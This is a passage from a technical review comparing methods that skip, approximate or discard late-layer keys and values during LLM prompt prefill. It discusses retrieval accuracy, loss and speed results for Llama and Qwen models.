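POP and RidgeFill test slightly different claims. POP zero-ablates many layers together. RidgeFill resembles Li and Janson's learned constants, but uses a linear function instead of a constant. Even if RidgeFill succeeds, later tokens may still use what the omitted layers add, as long as a linear map can reproduce it from the lower state.

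For a direct comparison, Johnston and Smith also copied the lower state up unchanged, as POP does, while keeping the same 4,096 tokens at full depth. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Retrieval is the share of hidden facts the model found in the shortened part of a long text. The loss covers tokens in long documents that the model could not copy from earlier in the text.

| Layers run on the whole prompt | Retrieval, copied state | Retrieval, linear map | Added loss, copied state (nats) | Added loss, linear map (nats) |
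| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 of 32 | 11.6% | 60.7% | 0.505 | 1.006 |
| 16 of 32 | 83.6% | 96.1% | 0.563 | 0.085 |
| 20 of 32 | 95.0% | 98.7% | 0.406 | 0.030 |

With 20 layers, the linear map removes more than 90% of the loss that copying adds, so most of that loss must come from giving the upper layers unsuitable inputs. Whatever the last 12 layers compute at distant context tokens beyond a linear function of the lower state lowers the loss on these predictions by only about 0.03 nats.

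With 12 layers, the map recovers many more of the hidden facts than copying does but makes the loss worse. Johnston and Smith traced the higher loss to the keys. Replacing the predicted keys with the true ones removed 97% of the added loss, and just rescaling the predicted keys removed half. Llama does not normalize its keys, so an error in their length directly changes how much attention a token receives. The two Qwen models in the study do normalize their keys, and neither method added more than 0.05 nats to their loss at any depth tested.

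But a small increase in average loss can be misleading. In Qwen3-8B with 13 of 36 layers, copying retrieved 44.0% of the hidden facts and the linear map retrieved 93.7%, even though copying added less loss (0.026 nats versus 0.044). Most tokens in a document depend little on distant context, so averaging hides the damage to the tokens that depend on it more. Averaging can also hide such damage in a depth profile.

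The version for Qwen3.8-27B runs only 16 of the 64 layers on the whole prompt, but runs all 64 on 28% to 31% of the earlier tokens, mostly those that the end of the prompt attends to. It was 1.25 to 1.31 times faster with prompts of 16,000 to 120,000 tokens. Scores fell by 1.2 and 1.4 points at two lengths on the long-text benchmark RULER, and by 1.4 points on LongBench v2. The confidence intervals for these changes include zero, but also losses of several points.

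Training the approximation helps further. SwiftKV, an earlier method, trains the upper layers' projections to take a lower layer's state as input. Johnston and Smith tested it on Llama with 16 layers and the same 4,096 tokens at full depth. On tokens that the model predicts much worse without distant context, SwiftKV increased the loss by 0.12 nats and the untrained linear map increased it by 0.34, so the state after 16 layers held more usable information than the untrained map had passed on. *DepthGraft* (2026) also runs only the last prompt token through the deepest third of the layers. It reconstructs the keys and values for those layers from those of lower layers, which saves about a third of the cache.

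### Removing the prompt from the upper layers

Other methods don't approximate the prompt's upper-layer keys and values. SPEED, introduced in *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), stores the prompt's keys and values only in the lower layers, except for those of the start-of-text marker. The upper layers can attend to that marker and the answer so far, but not to the prompt. SPEED therefore tests whether predicting later tokens requires attention to the prompt, in any form, above a certain depth.

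Oh and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions, once normally and once with each cutoff. They also applied the cutoff to the normally trained model without further training. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for the first three tasks and a similarity score for summaries.

| Layers that can read the prompt | Trained for the cutoff? | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | One hidden fact | News summaries |
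| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 of 32 | – | 55.4 | 78.3 | 93.3 | 24.7 |
| 28 of 32 | No | 55.3 | 77.5 | 93.2 | 20.8 |
| 24 of 32 | No | 37.5 | 66.9 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| 24 of 32 | Yes | 55.4 | 78.9 | 94.7 | 24.6 |
| 16 of 32 | Yes | 29.1 | 37.6 | 44.2 | 22.4 |

The untrained rows are the most informative about an ordinary model. Its top four layers hardly need the prompt to answer these questions, though they do need it for summaries. Layers 25 to 28 need it for the questions too. POP gave those same layers states from layer 22 and lost little performance, so they apparently need the prompt but not its fully processed form. This conclusion is tentative because the two studies used differently trained versions of Llama, and the untrained cutoff appears to have removed the start marker too.

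That marker still improves results after training. With 24 layers, the average over 11 benchmarks was 51.4 for the intact model, 51.2 for SPEED with the marker and 49.1 without it. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, 10.3% of the answers ended in repetition loops without the marker and none did with it. The marker carries no information about the prompt, so the attention sink probably explains the difference.

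The upper layers still need to attend to earlier answer tokens. Oh and colleagues also trained the model with attention restricted above layer 24, so that each answer token could attend only to itself and the start marker. The average score fell from 51.2 to 47.2. The evidence that late layers do little for later tokens is therefore weaker for the answer than for the prompt. However, the drop shows only that late layers use earlier answer tokens, and states from a lower layer might work just as well.

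SPEED also makes decoding faster, because the upper layers don't read a long cache. At 128,000 tokens and a cutoff of 24 layers, the first token came 1.33 times faster, later tokens came 1.22 times faster, and the cache used 25% less memory.

In *TokenGate*, Patel, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) use a small network at an early layer, usually the second, to score every prompt token. Only the highest-scoring tokens continue, and the layers above neither process the others nor store anything for them. Choosing the top tokens gives no gradient, so the method also adds each token's score to its attention logit in the higher layers, which lets training adjust the scores. They trained Qwen3-1.7B separately for each of five tasks. Prefill became 1.4 to 11.3 times faster and used 1.5 to 3.4 times less memory, with the same accuracy as a model trained on the full text.

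Those are by far the largest savings, but they are weak evidence about late layers, because the kept tokens still go through every layer and the others skip nearly all the middle layers too. Training can also move information between tokens. When Patel and colleagues kept tokens at random, the model trained with the gate still did better than an ordinarily trained one, probably because it had learned to spread information more widely.

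*FastKV* (Jo, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea without training. It runs the full prompt to about the middle of the model, then passes on only the 20% of tokens that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt. Accuracy on the LongBench benchmark stayed within 1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 512 most attended tokens changed quickly from layer to layer up to layer 15 and much more slowly after that, so selecting tokens in the middle of the model is safer than selecting them in the early layers.

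The methods that involve no training give better evidence about depth profiles because they leave the model unchanged. A model that succeeds after training has learned to do without late-layer computation on the prompt, but it may have relied on that computation before.

| | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approximates late keys and values | POP, RidgeFill | SwiftKV |
| Discards late keys and values | FastKV | SPEED, TokenGate |

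### Which tasks suffer most

The clearest failures occur on long prompts where the model has to pick out one detail among similar ones. With RidgeFill and 12 of 32 layers, Llama found a single hidden number in about 78% of cases at both 8,000 and 64,000 tokens. When the text contained several labeled numbers and Llama had to find a particular one, retrieval accuracy fell from 80% to 21% as the text grew.

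Exact strings are also easily corrupted. In an early test on a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, RidgeFill gave 17 wrong numbers, 13 of which were wrong only in the last digit. In a later run, it retrieved 26 of 36 hidden numbers. Using exact late keys and values for only the tokens with digits, which made up 2% to 6% of the prompt, raised this to all 36. The answer can therefore depend on late-layer computation at a few context tokens even when most tokens can skip it.

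Scores also seem to drop on tasks that require collecting information from the whole text. On RULER's task of listing the most common words, Qwen3.8-27B with RidgeFill dropped from 64.0% to 54.0% at 16,000 tokens and from 82.0% to 68.5% at 32,000. With only 20 items at each length, these drops could be due to chance. Johnston and Smith also ran POP on Qwen3-8B. With POP, the model found the hidden facts 98.7% of the time, the same as the intact model, but its average over eight RULER tasks, four of which involve no hidden facts, fell from 91.8% to 86.3%.

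In SPEED, instruction-following scores fell from 36.1 at full depth to 33.9 with 24 layers and 29.9 with 16. Programming scores held up much better, at 74.6, 75.4 and 71.0 for the same depths. Oh and colleagues found that the intact model read programming prompts most selectively at layer 3, compared with layers 13 to 15 for other tasks, which may be why skipping late layers hurts programming less.

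A slightly wrong key does the most harm where many similar keys compete for attention, so imperfect approximation would produce much the same pattern of failures even if late layers did not sharpen the details that distinguish similar tokens. The loss on tokens that depend most on distant context is a better measure of how much skipping late layers matters. With POP's usual cutoff, this loss rose by 0.24 to 0.28 nats in all three of the smaller models that Johnston and Smith tested, even though those models still found 93% to 100% of the hidden facts. A rise of 0.25 nats lowers the probability of the right token by about 22%. Some of the rise must be due to the unsuitable inputs that POP gives the upper layers, so the work that the last third of the layers does on the prompt probably reduces loss by less than this.
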